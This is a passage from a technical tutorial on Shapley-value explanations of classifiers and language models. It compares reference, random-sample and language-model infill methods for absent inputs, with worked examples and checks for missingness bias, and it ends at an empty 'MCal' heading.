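Merrick and Taly read every such explanation as a contrast, explaining why the model gave this output rather than the one it gives for r. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this reading to social science research finding that people explain events to each other by contrasting them with something else. For example, to explain why a student's essay got a B+, one would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

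The choice of reference samples can change which inputs look important. Merrick and Taly explain why a model gave a rejected loan applicant a default-risk score of 0.28. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each get a Shapley value of 0.00 when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the comparison is only with accepted applicants. These values are still small beside the 0.11 for recently opened accounts, but a rejected applicant who saw only the first set would conclude that income had no effect.

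Chen, Lundberg and Lee found a larger shift when explaining a model that predicts death within fifteen years. When a 74-year-old man is compared with the general population, age and sex have the largest attributions. When he is compared with other older men, sex has no attribution, age has a smaller one, and physical activity has a much larger one because he is active for his age. A doctor advising him would probably want the comparison with older men, while someone checking how heavily the model relies on age would want the comparison with the general population.

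### Choosing a reference

For records, an average person seems the natural reference. Setting every field to zero instead makes the explanation depend on how the data are encoded. In a linear example from Chen and colleagues, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data encode men as 0, and −10 if they encode women as 0, though the model's predictions are the same. Averages avoid this problem but create people who are half female. A prompt needs words, so the analyst has to use the most common category for each field instead, and whole sentences have no average.

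The usual substitute is a neutral text, like the comparison sentence in Chen and Guo's FinBERT example. But a sentence that is neutral as a whole can contain words that shift the score when mixed with words from another text. Lu gives examples from a classifier that rates the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. The probability of "negative" is 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief" and 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief". If "practice" is the replacement, adding "plot" appears to make the review much less negative, but that effect is due as much to "practice" as to "plot". Even replacing "plot" with the near-synonym "script" in "plot is fun but vague" raises the probability from 0.71 to 0.82. Lu's replacements came from a language model, but random samples from other reviews could contain the same words.

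Lu proposes that a replacement word is uninformative only if the probability of each label given that word equals the label's overall probability, p(y | x′) = p(y). Lu acknowledges that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. The word "not", for example, might meet it on its own and still reverse a sentence's meaning. Because p(y) depends on the dataset, in practice Lu prefers words that leave the classifier most uncertain, and multiplies the score by a weight between 0 and 1 that measures this uncertainty. The weight applies only to the run without the player and depends on which player is being added. The same coalition can therefore have two different values, and the results need not add up to the usual total.

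An untrained padding token is no safer, because its embedding could lie very close to some words and far from others, as *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out.

Choosing a matched text, which differs from the original only in the respects that matter to the question, is often easier than finding a neutral one. Miglani and colleagues advise picking a reference that fits the context. For example, their template about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, can use replacements that describe Sarah, a doctor in Seattle, Washington. Readers need to know which city, or which list of cities, replaced "Palm Coast" to interpret its score of +1.08 towards "golfing". Their software accepts a list of alternatives or a function that draws them, such as one that picks common first names.

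The original and reference texts both make sense, but mixtures of them may not. Some coalitions pair Dave with "Her personal interests" or put Palm Coast in Washington state. Miglani and colleagues suggest merging name with pronoun and city with state, which leaves three players and eight prompts. If the reference changes only the name and pronoun, that merged player gets the whole difference and two prompts are enough. The result is easy to interpret but applies only to lawyers in Palm Coast.

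Matching can also keep unhelpful answers out of an explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant should be compared with a reference that has the same age and other unchangeable characteristics, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. This suits advice but would be a poor way to audit the model for age discrimination, because age gets zero credit by construction.

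### PRISM and the reference person

In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a reference because they don't trust leaving facts blank. Their method, PRISM, prompts a language model to estimate the probability of an event, such as a stroke or a loan default, and estimates how much each fact about the case contributes. It then adds the contributions to a base rate to produce a new probability.

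The version for tabular data saves queries by putting many variants of one record into a single table. Each fact has ten pairs of rows that differ only in that fact, with the other facts present or absent at random. The model scores each row's risk from 1 to 10. Nan and colleagues argue that leaving absent cells blank, or writing "unknown" or "not provided", would bias the scores, since the model may overestimate a person's risk of disease only because some information is "unknown". They instead fill these cells from a fixed reference person, whose values are either near the population average or the most common category.

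In their illustration, the patient is 79, with hypertension and a body mass index of 22.3. One pair of rows keeps the hypertension and the body mass index. With blanks, this pair would compare a person of unstated age with a 79-year-old, and neither row would mention heart disease. With the reference, it compares a 40-year-old with a 79-year-old, both with hypertension and without heart disease. Another pair drops the hypertension, so both rows list it as "no". Suppose, with invented figures, that the model estimates the risk at 10 and 40 per cent in the first pair, and at 5 and 20 per cent in the second. The differences in log-odds are 1.79 and 1.56, averaging about 1.67.

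As Nan and colleagues point out, this number measures the effect of the patient being 79 instead of the reference age of 40. It would probably be close to zero with a reference age of 78, and it might be negative with a reference age of 90. If blanks were used instead of a reference, the number would measure the effect of learning that the patient is 79.

Two of their real cases show how to read the results. The contributions are in log-odds.

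| Fact | Reference person | Patient A | Contribution | Patient B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | 82 | +1.17 | 52 | +0.57 |
| Hypertension | No | Yes | +1.64 | Yes | +1.41 |
| Heart disease | No | Yes | +0.66 | No | 0.00 |
| Smoking | Never | Smokes | +0.85 | Never | 0.00 |
| Sex | Male | Female | −0.08 | Female | 0.00 |
| Glucose | 90 | 84 | 0.00 | 95 | +0.51 |
| Residence | Rural | Rural | 0.00 | Urban | 0.00 |
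| Total, with three other facts at zero | | | +4.24 | | +2.49 |

Patient B's value for heart disease had to be zero, because the reference person has no heart disease either. The zero for living in a city is informative, because Patient B differs from the reference person on this feature and the model's scores still did not change. The glucose figures look like noise, since a reading of 95 instead of 90 adds 0.51, while another patient's reading of 224 adds only 0.62. A ten-point scale is also coarse for small risks. If a score of 1 means 10 per cent and 2 means 20 per cent, moving from 1 to 2 raises the log-odds by 0.81.

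The probabilities also depend on the starting point. Nan and colleagues start these cases from a base rate of 1 per cent, which gives patient A a 41 per cent risk of stroke. Under their formula, the starting point should be the reference person's risk, which averaged 0.1 per cent when they asked a model for it five times. Starting from 0.1 per cent would put patient A's risk at about 6.5 per cent. The difference would matter to a patient, although it doesn't change the ranking of patients or the accuracy measures in the paper.

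PRISM's total may not match the model's direct estimate for the full record, because the method draws separate coalitions for every fact and the model's scores vary. The contributions therefore explain PRISM's new probability, not necessarily the answer the model would have given directly.

PRISM performs fairly well as a predictor. With GPT-4.1-mini, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one is 0.851 for income and 0.814 for stroke, compared with 0.819 and 0.816 for the best alternative. The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.03. These results do not test the reference, because the alternatives differ from PRISM in much more than how they fill in absent factors. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix compares a reference with blanks or tries a second reference person, so no measurement yet supports the claim that blanks bias the estimates. PRISM's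 version for free text, which the paper applies to hospital notes, apple prices and football matches, omits the absent factors.

### Random words in running text

The words of two sentences do not line up the way the fields of two records do. Lu's procedure for text draws a random order of the words and a random text from the dataset. It keeps the words that come before word i in that order and fills the positions that come after it in the order from the sampled text. It then runs the classifier twice, once with word i and once with the sampled word in its place. For example, if the original text is "most new movies have a bright sheen" and the sample is "a technical triumph and an extraordinary bore", which also has seven words, keeping the first four words gives "most new movies have an extraordinary bore".

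That result is fluent partly because the kept words happen to be adjacent. Keeping only "movies" and "sheen" gives "a technical movies and an extraordinary sheen", and keeping only "bright" gives "a technical triumph and an bright bore". Most coalitions scatter the kept words in this way. The sampled words also add their own sentiment. "Bore" makes the first mixture negative, so the credit "sheen" receives in that run comes largely from removing "bore". Averaging over many samples evens out this added sentiment, but many of the mixtures are still ungrammatical.

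Copying by position requires a sampled word for every gap, but texts differ in length. The cleanest solution is to sample only texts with the same number of words, which works for short reviews but leaves few candidates for long documents. Cutting a longer sample is easy but may lose the end of a sentence. Padding a shorter one brings back the markers that sampled words were meant to avoid. Texts should be aligned by whole words, because two seven-word sentences may have different numbers of tokens, and swapping token by token can join part of one word to part of another.

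An analyst could also draw a separate word for each gap from the whole dataset. This removes the length problem but breaks up phrases such as "an extraordinary bore". Restricting each draw to the same part of speech would prevent some of the worst grammatical errors, but the replacement would then depend on the word it is supposed to hide. Swapping whole sentences or fields usually disrupts the text less than any of these methods, if the question allows players that large.

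The main advantage of random samples is that they require only a few hundred texts and no second model. The filled-in words also don't depend on the words kept, so keeping "bad" does not cause a removed "not" to be filled back in, as it did with the infill in the two-word example. Merrick and Taly prove that, with this method, an input that has no effect on the model's output always gets a Shapley value of zero. v(∅) is the average score of real texts, which is easier to defend than the score of a row of masks.

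However, this approach produces many impossible sentences. Because every coalition size counts equally, nearly all of the calculation for a twenty-word review uses splices of two unrelated texts. A classifier trained on real reviews was not trained to score such splices sensibly. Supporters of marginal and conditional filling have long disagreed about whether this is worse than letting the kept words shape the replacements.

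## Letting a language model fill the gaps

Conditional filling lets the kept words x_S shape the replacements z:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S,z)\bigr]$$

If a coalition keeps "plot", "not" and "original" from "The plot was not very original", the language model might fill the gaps with "This", "is" and "particularly". The classifier then scores a sentence that a reviewer could have written.

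An analyst could find the replacements in a dataset by collecting the texts that share the kept words. This works for records with a few yes-or-no fields but not for text, because hardly any two texts share even five words in the same places. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, in which no other record shares any value with the input. Every nonempty coalition then matches only the input. The first player to arrive gets the entire difference f(x) − v(∅), and averaging over the orders gives all players the same value. A language model avoids this problem because it can assign probabilities to combinations of words that no dataset contains.

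For each coalition, the procedure is:

1. Put a mask in place of every absent word.
2. Sample a full set of replacements from the language model (the infill model).
3. Run the model under explanation on the completed text and record its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times and average the scores.

Only the infill model receives the masks. The model being explained receives the completed text, which is as close to ordinary text as the infill model can make it.

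### Sampling the replacements

Several studies use BERT to generate replacements. BERT was trained with few tokens masked in each text, so it is probably much better at filling one or two gaps than twenty. *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language* (2026) rates samples with MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles real text (1 is best). Small BERT-style models scored 0.88 to 0.95 when filling gaps, but 0.13 to 0.43 in unconditional generation, the setting nearest to an empty coalition. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) used BERT on 1,000 texts at mask rates far above those in its training. BERT's probabilities still distinguished between arrangements of the same text, but the paper does not claim that they are accurate.

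Masked diffusion models are a better match because they are trained at every mask rate. An appendix to *Discretizing Continuous Time Series for Imputation with Masked Diffusion Training* (2026) explains that each step copies the kept tokens unchanged and restores only masked ones. A chat model told to fill in the blanks may instead reword the kept text, so the analyst has to check that every kept word is still there.

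BERT also gives a separate list of probabilities for each masked position and no joint probability for several positions together, as *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) points out. Independent draws can therefore join words that don't belong together. In "She moved to [MASK] [MASK]", both "New York" and "Los Angeles" are likely, but independent draws will sometimes produce "New Angeles". The remedy is to sample one word, insert it, and run BERT again for the next:

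$$p(a,b\mid x_S)=p(a\mid x_S)\,p(b\mid x_S,a)$$

This takes one run of the infill model for each absent token, so a coalition with ten gaps needs ten runs per draw.

The length of the infill is another choice. BERT puts exactly one token in each masked position, so the number of masks reveals how long the missing part was, and a gap of six tokens may suggest the name of a drug. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) describes infilling models that can replace a span of unknown length. If the length is free, the gap in "The plot was ___ original" can be left empty to give "The plot was original", which is impossible when the infill must be one token. But the length of the text then varies from draw to draw, and a long infill may add new claims.

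The number of draws needed depends on how much the scores vary. In the earlier two-word example, the three equally likely infills around "bad" scored 0.7, 0.05 and 0.15, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Ten draws give a standard error of about 0.09, and a hundred give about 0.03. Individual coalitions don't need such precise estimates, because the errors average out over the orders. Even one fresh draw per coalition gives the right Shapley values on average.

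This is true only if v(S) is the average of the scores. With log-odds as the score, the three infills average −1.28, but averaging their probabilities and then converting to log-odds gives −0.85. Averaging probabilities first defines a different v(S), and its estimates are biased when there are few draws. Using only the most likely infill takes even less computation, but it amounts to a reference filling with a different reference for each coalition.

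### Realistic inputs against inputs the model uses

Papers also use the names "observational" and "on-manifold" for conditional filling, and "marginal", "interventional" and "off-manifold" for random-sample filling.

The case for conditional filling is that a model's output on an impossible input is poor evidence of its behaviour on real ones. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, using 10,000 artificial records of 20 readings each. In an ordinary record, all the readings cluster around the same value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five cluster around the other value. An outlier detector classified every record correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the largest Shapley values. With random-sample filling, a quarter of the explanations failed this check at very low noise and two-thirds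 failed at the highest noise level. Conditional filling had a far lower error rate. Random-sample filling did worse because splicing two ordinary records can create an outlier. However, Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their artificial data and could sample from it directly, which nobody can do for text.

In their other main experiment, they trained a network to predict from census records whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The original and fine-tuned versions made the same predictions on 98.5 per cent of the data. Under random-sample filling, the importance of sex fell to zero after fine-tuning, while conditional filling gave similar explanations for both versions. Frye and colleagues conclude that random-sample filling can hide a bias that still affects a model's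 predictions through other fields.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue against conditioning on the known inputs. They treat a program's inputs as causes of its output, however the corresponding things in the world are related. To find the effect of setting one input, they would set it and leave the others at their usual distribution. Conditioning on its value also shifts the inputs that correlate with it, which mixes their effects with its own. SHAP's original theory used conditional averages, which its software approximated with random samples. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was itself the right method, and they wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" it.

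Their example has two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and a model that reads only the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the two fillings give these values of v:

| Inputs kept | Random-sample filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Under random-sample filling, the Shapley values are:

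- x₁: ½[(1 − ½) + (1 − ½)] = 1/2
- x₂: ½[(½ − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 0

Under conditional filling, they are:

- x₁: ½[(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 1/4
- x₂: ½[(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 1/4

The two methods give different outputs only when x₂ alone is kept. Random-sample filling then draws x₁ independently of x₂, so the output is 1 half the time. Conditional filling sets x₁ to 1 because x₂ is 1, so the output is always 1. The random-sample values, (1/2, 0), measure how the output depends on what someone enters for each input. The conditional values, (1/4, 1/4), measure how much learning each input tells us about the output. The conditional value for x₂ is above zero because someone who knows only that x₂ is 1 can predict the output with certainty, even though the model never uses x₂.

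Small changes to the example show the weakness of each filling method. A model that uses only x₂ also gets (1/4, 1/4) under conditional filling, so we cannot tell from these values which input a model uses. The model x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) has the same output as f on every input that can occur, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Conditional filling again gives (1/4, 1/4), but random-sample filling gives (5.5, −5). Those values come entirely from inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur.

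Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22" and criticize both kinds of filling. They attribute to Merrick and Taly the objection that conditional filling gives credit to unused inputs, and add that its values depend on which redundant inputs count as players. In the example, x₁ gets 1/2 if it is the only player and 1/4 if its copy x₂ is also a player. When there are other players, adding a copy can change their values too. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore disagree because only one included a proxy for a sensitive field. Kumar and colleagues also cite work against random-sample filling, which shows that a model can discriminate on ordinary inputs but behave differently on spliced ones, so that its explanation looks fair.

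One solution is to choose the filling method according to the explanation's purpose, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) support with two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. In one, hypothetical loan applicants lowered their predicted risk of default by setting up to ten features to the average, in order of Shapley value. The ranking from random-sample filling lowered the risk much faster than the conditional ranking. In the other, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The loan result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was linear. Setting feature i to its average lowers a linear model's log-odds by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly the feature's Shapley value under random-sample filling, so that ranking was bound to do well. In the gene experiment, random-sample filling could also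 respect the correlations when the model was trained with a method that spreads weight over correlated genes.

The choice between these approaches is still disputed. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) criticises random-sample filling for being sensitive to unrealistic inputs and conditional filling for depending heavily on the data distribution. It proposes keeping the interventional approach but restricting it to realistic inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. It also cites Frye and colleagues for the interventional approach and Sundararajan and Najmi for the observational one, the reverse of how Chen, Janizek and colleagues group them. Because the labels are used inconsistently, a paper's formula for v(S) is a more reliable guide to its approach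 than the label it uses.

The purpose of the explanation matters more for text than for most tabular data, because nearly every word helps to predict its neighbours. Someone rewriting a prompt wants to know what happens when one word changes and the rest stay the same, and conditional filling does not show this. Someone asking what information in a document supports a classification may accept that two phrases carrying the same information share the credit.

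### When the removed word comes back

An infill model can restore the very word that the analyst removed. Suppose only one word is absent and the infill model returns it with probability p. The drop in score is then

$$f(x)-v(N\setminus\{i\})=(1-p)\,\bigl[f(x)-\bar f\,\bigr]$$

where f̄ is the average score with other words in the gap. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, give the example of a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT assigns "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so only about 2 per cent of the effect of replacing the word can show up in its score, however much the classifier relies on it. Across film reviews, sentence pairs and reading-comprehension passages, BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 49, 60 and 65 per cent of the time. These figures understate the problem, because a synonym can restore the meaning without restoring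 the word. If "awful" replaces "terrible", a sentiment score will hardly move.

In a Shapley calculation, such words share credit instead of losing all of it. Under conditional filling, removing either of the two equal inputs above alone changes nothing, but each still gets 1/4 because in some orders it is added before its copy. Similarly, "stepping" can regain some credit in coalitions that lack "stone". But words that only help the infill model guess an important word also take part of that word's credit.

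Pham and colleagues considered forbidding the infill model from returning the original word, but pointed out that the remaining candidates may all be implausible. For "stepping", the next most likely words are "rolling", with a probability of 0.005, and "casting", with 0.002. A ban also changes what the explanation measures. Barring "not" from its own gap, for example, makes affirmative sentences more likely, so the explanation moves towards comparing a claim with its denial.

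### Input marginalization and its critics

Early work applying this idea to text removed one word at a time from an otherwise complete text, so its results are not Shapley values. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) mask a word, use BERT to estimate the likelihood of each possible replacement, and average the classifier's probabilities, weighted by those likelihoods. To save time, they skip candidates with a likelihood of 0.00001 or less and rescale the remaining likelihoods. The word's score is the log-odds for the original text minus the log-odds for this average.

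One of their examples is "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. When BERT fills the gap instead, it nearly always restores the comma. Filling it with "not" would lower the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it reduces the average by about 0.001.

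To test input marginalization, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring words in 700 film reviews with words from BERT, up to a fifth of each review, and tracked the predicted probability. A smaller area under the curve means the method found more influential words. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for replacement with the unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding. Input marginalization also gave lower average scores than padding to words that human annotators had labelled neutral (0.053 against 0.175). That comparison is weak evidence, since many neutral words are easy to predict and would score near zero even if the classifier depended on them.

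Pham and colleagues reproduced the advantage, then compared input marginalization with plain deletion, which Kim and colleagues had not done. Each method did better when the test removed words the same way the method did. When the test replaced words using BERT, input marginalization had an area of 0.492 and deletion had 0.507, where lower is better. When the test deleted words, input marginalization had 0.473 and deletion had 0.424.

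They therefore tried other checks. In one, they removed the top-scoring tenth of the words from every review and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell to 74.6 per cent when they removed the words that deletion ranked highest, and to 76.2 per cent when they removed those that input marginalization ranked highest. A bigger fall indicates a better ranking, and this difference was statistically significant. None of the five other comparisons, which removed more words or replaced them using BERT, showed a significant difference. Deletion also agreed better overall with the words that people had highlighted as important. Randomizing the classifier's last layer changed the sign of a word's score 71 per cent of the time under deletion and 62 per cent under input marginalization. One would expect this if BERT's predictions partly determine the scores from input marginalization.

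These results are evidence against conditional filling for removing single words, but they are weaker evidence about Shapley values, which depend on texts with many gaps. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered classification accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so BERT had little distortion to repair. Deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. They removed this many words using LIME, which estimates each word's influence from many randomly thinned copies of a text. Filling LIME's gaps with BERT's most likely words gave slightly but consistently better results in the retraining checks, though it did not improve agreement with human highlights. Although LIME scores are not Shapley values, this experiment is more relevant than the single-word one because a Shapley calculation also removes half the words on average.

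*Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (Chen, Jiang and Tu, 2024) uses input marginalization during training to make a model rely more on words that annotators consider important. It compares replacements from BERT with words drawn by overall frequency or uniformly from the vocabulary. When it replaces several words at once, it weights each new sentence by the average of its replacement probabilities, because multiplying them would let one sentence dominate. This weighting is practical for training, but the result is no longer an average over likely texts. Lu later used language-model replacements in a Shapley calculation and compared them with random ones.

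### Recent estimators and what they average over

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does without a second model. In this 2026 paper, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues score each prompt token by how much it raises the probability of the response that the model gave. Because the model reads from left to right, they use Bayes' rule to take account of the text after the token. The weight of a candidate t for the gap is

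$$w(t)\propto \Pr(t\mid \text{earlier tokens})\times\Pr(\text{later tokens}\mid\text{earlier tokens},\,t)$$

A candidate replacement gets a high weight if it fits what comes before and makes what comes after likely. The original token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the real prompt and its weighted average probability over all candidates. This requires the model's probabilities for prompt tokens, which most commercial chat services don't provide.

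The average covers one token at a time, with the rest of the prompt in place, so this is a conditional leave-one-out score, not a Shapley value. Predictable tokens have the same problem as in input marginalization. Across seven prompts and eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues interpret such tokens as already implied by the context. The model may still use them despite their low scores.

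Work on tables has concentrated on estimating conditional Shapley values, where each coalition's value is an average over all the fields absent from it. One approach avoids sampling replacements by training a model to predict f(x) from the kept fields. This works because the conditional average v(S) is the prediction that minimizes squared error. Frye and colleagues did this for images of handwritten digits and got a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.026 when they sampled from a generative model and 0.045 for random splices. The trained predictor also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model being explained.

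Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid most of the computation needed for training. They use TabPFN, a network that takes a whole dataset as input and makes predictions without further training, so they can fit a separate prediction for each coalition. It was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons and only marginally worse in the others. Their simulations had eight fields, which form 256 coalitions. A twenty-word sentence forms about a million, so the approach does not apply directly to text. A text version could fine-tune one masked language model to predict the classifier's score from partly masked texts, but it would produce no filled-in sentences to inspect.

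*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that for decision trees and linear regression, exact conditional values can be NP-hard to compute (no known algorithm is fast in every case), while reference and random-sample values take only polynomial time. For several kinds of neural network, all three are hard to compute. An analyst explaining a language model will have to approximate the values with any filling, and conditional filling adds the work of estimating the distribution of the missing words.

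### The infill model's biases

Errors in that distribution change the explanation even when the model being explained stays the same. In the "not bad" example, the infill model put "not" before "bad" a third of the time, and both words got a Shapley value of +0.10. Suppose another infill model puts "not" there 60 per cent of the time and chooses "very" and "so" 20 per cent of the time each. The score for "bad" alone rises from 0.30 to 0.46, so the Shapley value of "bad" rises to +0.18 and that of "not" falls to +0.02.

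Social stereotypes can enter in the same way. Suppose an audit tests whether a hiring classifier uses the pronoun in "The nurse said she could start in May". If the infill model nearly always restores "she" after "nurse", the pronoun gets little credit, and some of the credit it should get goes to "nurse". The amount depends on how strongly the infill model's training text linked nurses with women, and that link may be stronger or weaker in the applications the classifier processes.

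Shilpika and colleagues use one model for both jobs, which removes the mismatch between two models but keeps the bias. In a prompt that begins "The police officer walked into the room", a small Llama model gave "customs" and "security" much higher probabilities than "police", so the score for "police" largely reflects a comparison with customs and security officers. Fine-tuning the infill model on texts from the right domain may help, but when Pham and colleagues tried this with film reviews, the explanations agreed no better with human highlights. Anyone who publishes a conditional explanation should name the infill model and keep a sample of its completed texts, which show what each word was compared with.

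## Finding and correcting distortion caused by the filling

Replacing a word can change a model's output both because the word's information is lost and because the model responds to the replacement. v(S) measures only the combined result, so the Shapley values include both effects.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the second effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, after studying image classifiers. When they blacked out square patches of photographs, the pictures looked a little like crosswords, and a standard network began to label them "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze". Its predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first, so lost information probably doesn't explain the changes. A transformer that skipped the missing patches, much like attention blocking in text, mostly kept its original predictions.

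A model's reaction to a text marker may be arbitrary. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a BERT classifier trained to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing a word with [MASK] compares its score with the model's score for [MASK] alone, which is the same for every word. [MASK] never occurred in the classifier's training, so its score depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. If one training run scored [MASK] at 0.2 and another at 0.8, a word scored at 0.5 would look positive in the first model and negative in the second. Hase and colleagues accept that the replacement really did change that particular model's output, but they object that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

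### Checks to run on v

The simplest check is to compare v(∅) with how common each class is in the data. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that these class shares are the ideal prediction for an input with no information. If 60 per cent of reviews are positive, a fully masked review should get a positive score of 0.6. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) reports that, with every token masked, RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class.

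For prompted models, *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) puts each of "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string in place of the text to classify, and averages the answer probabilities. This average depends on the examples in the prompt and their order, so an analyst has to recompute v(∅) whenever the fixed text changes.

A lopsided v(∅) can be correct. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that "N/A" may well deserve the label "neutral" or "non-hate" if the task has one. But the filling can also create the imbalance. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the model favours "entailment", perhaps because the two strings match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the dataset instead. An analyst can try several such inputs. If the model favours the same answer for all of them, the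 fixed prompt is probably responsible. If it favours that answer for only one, the filling is the likelier cause.

Random-sample filling passes this check almost automatically, because its v(∅) is the average score of real texts. Problems with it show up in the partly filled texts, so the next check is to remove 10, 20, 30 per cent of the words and so on from a few hundred texts and plot the average probability of each class. For an ideal classifier, the line is flat:

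$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y\mid x_S)\bigr]=P(y)$$

This holds at every removal rate if the words to remove are chosen at random. Losing information makes individual predictions less certain, but the increases and decreases cancel out. A sloping line therefore suggests distortion.

Accuracy is harder to interpret because removing words lowers it even for an ideal classifier. Hase and colleagues therefore removed the same random words under each of five fillings, so that any difference in accuracy came from the filling. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from ten random seeds and removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy was highest with [MASK] and attention blocking. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero embeddings than with [MASK], and RoBERTa's was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with attention blocking.

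Averaging over words proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points behind the best filling. This is surprising because this method should produce the most natural texts. The cause may be sentiment in the replacement words or BERT's difficulty with many gaps at once. A filling can therefore fail these checks even when its texts look natural.

The third check is to remove words that should not matter. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example from brain scans, where blacking out irrelevant areas changed a classifier's answer from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. It is harder to know what is irrelevant to the model in text, so an analyst can add a sentence such as "I watched it on a Tuesday" to a review and confirm that the score stays the same. If replacing that sentence with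 markers changes the score, the markers caused the change, because the model gave the review the same score with and without the sentence. Deletion always passes this check, since it restores the original review.

Averaging Shapley values by word and by position over many texts can reveal a similar problem. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that some attribution methods systematically favour commas, full stops or certain positions. A high average for commas is a reason to try another filling, though the model may in fact rely on commas.

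### A measure of missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues summarize the shift in predictions with one number. Let q_k be the share of complete texts that the model assigns to class k, and q′_k the share after random words have been replaced. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q'\,\|\,q)=\sum_k q'_k\ln\frac{q'_k}{q_k}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the class shares for altered texts from those for complete texts is zero when the shares are the same. If a model divides complete texts evenly between two classes but puts 90 per cent of the altered texts in one of them, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

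The measure counts only the class that the model ranks first, so it also penalizes justified uncertainty. Suppose two classes are equally common and markers have replaced every word, so that all inputs are identical. An ideal classifier then gives each class a probability of one half, but its top-ranked class is the same for every input. The class shares go from (½, ½) to (1, 0), and the measure is ln 2 (about 0.69), the worst possible score for two balanced classes.

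The problem also arises when only some words are missing. Suppose half of all reviews are negative, each negative review contains the word "awful", and nothing else distinguishes the classes. If each word is masked with probability ½, "awful" remains visible in a quarter of all reviews, and an ideal classifier labels these negative. A third of the remaining reviews are negative, so the classifier labels them all positive. The measure is 0.13 although every probability is correct. The average probability of "negative" is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½, so the plot of average probabilities correctly shows no distortion.

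A score of zero can also be misleading. A model that reversed all its answers on masked texts would score zero if the classes were balanced, because the share of answers in each class would not change.

Decker and colleagues separate lost information from wrong probabilities. They take the average fall in a classifier's log loss (its penalty for giving the correct class a low probability) when it sees the features in S instead of none, and prove that

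$$\text{gain}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\varnothing)+I(f_S;Y)-\mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

P_Y stands for the class shares and f_∅ for the prediction with everything absent. The first term measures how far that prediction is from the class shares. The second is the information the predictions still contain about the correct class Y. The third is the calibration error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. In the "awful" example, masking reduces the second term and leaves the third at zero. This calculation has the drawback of requiring correct labels, whereas the missingness-bias measure requires only the model's predictions.

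### MCal

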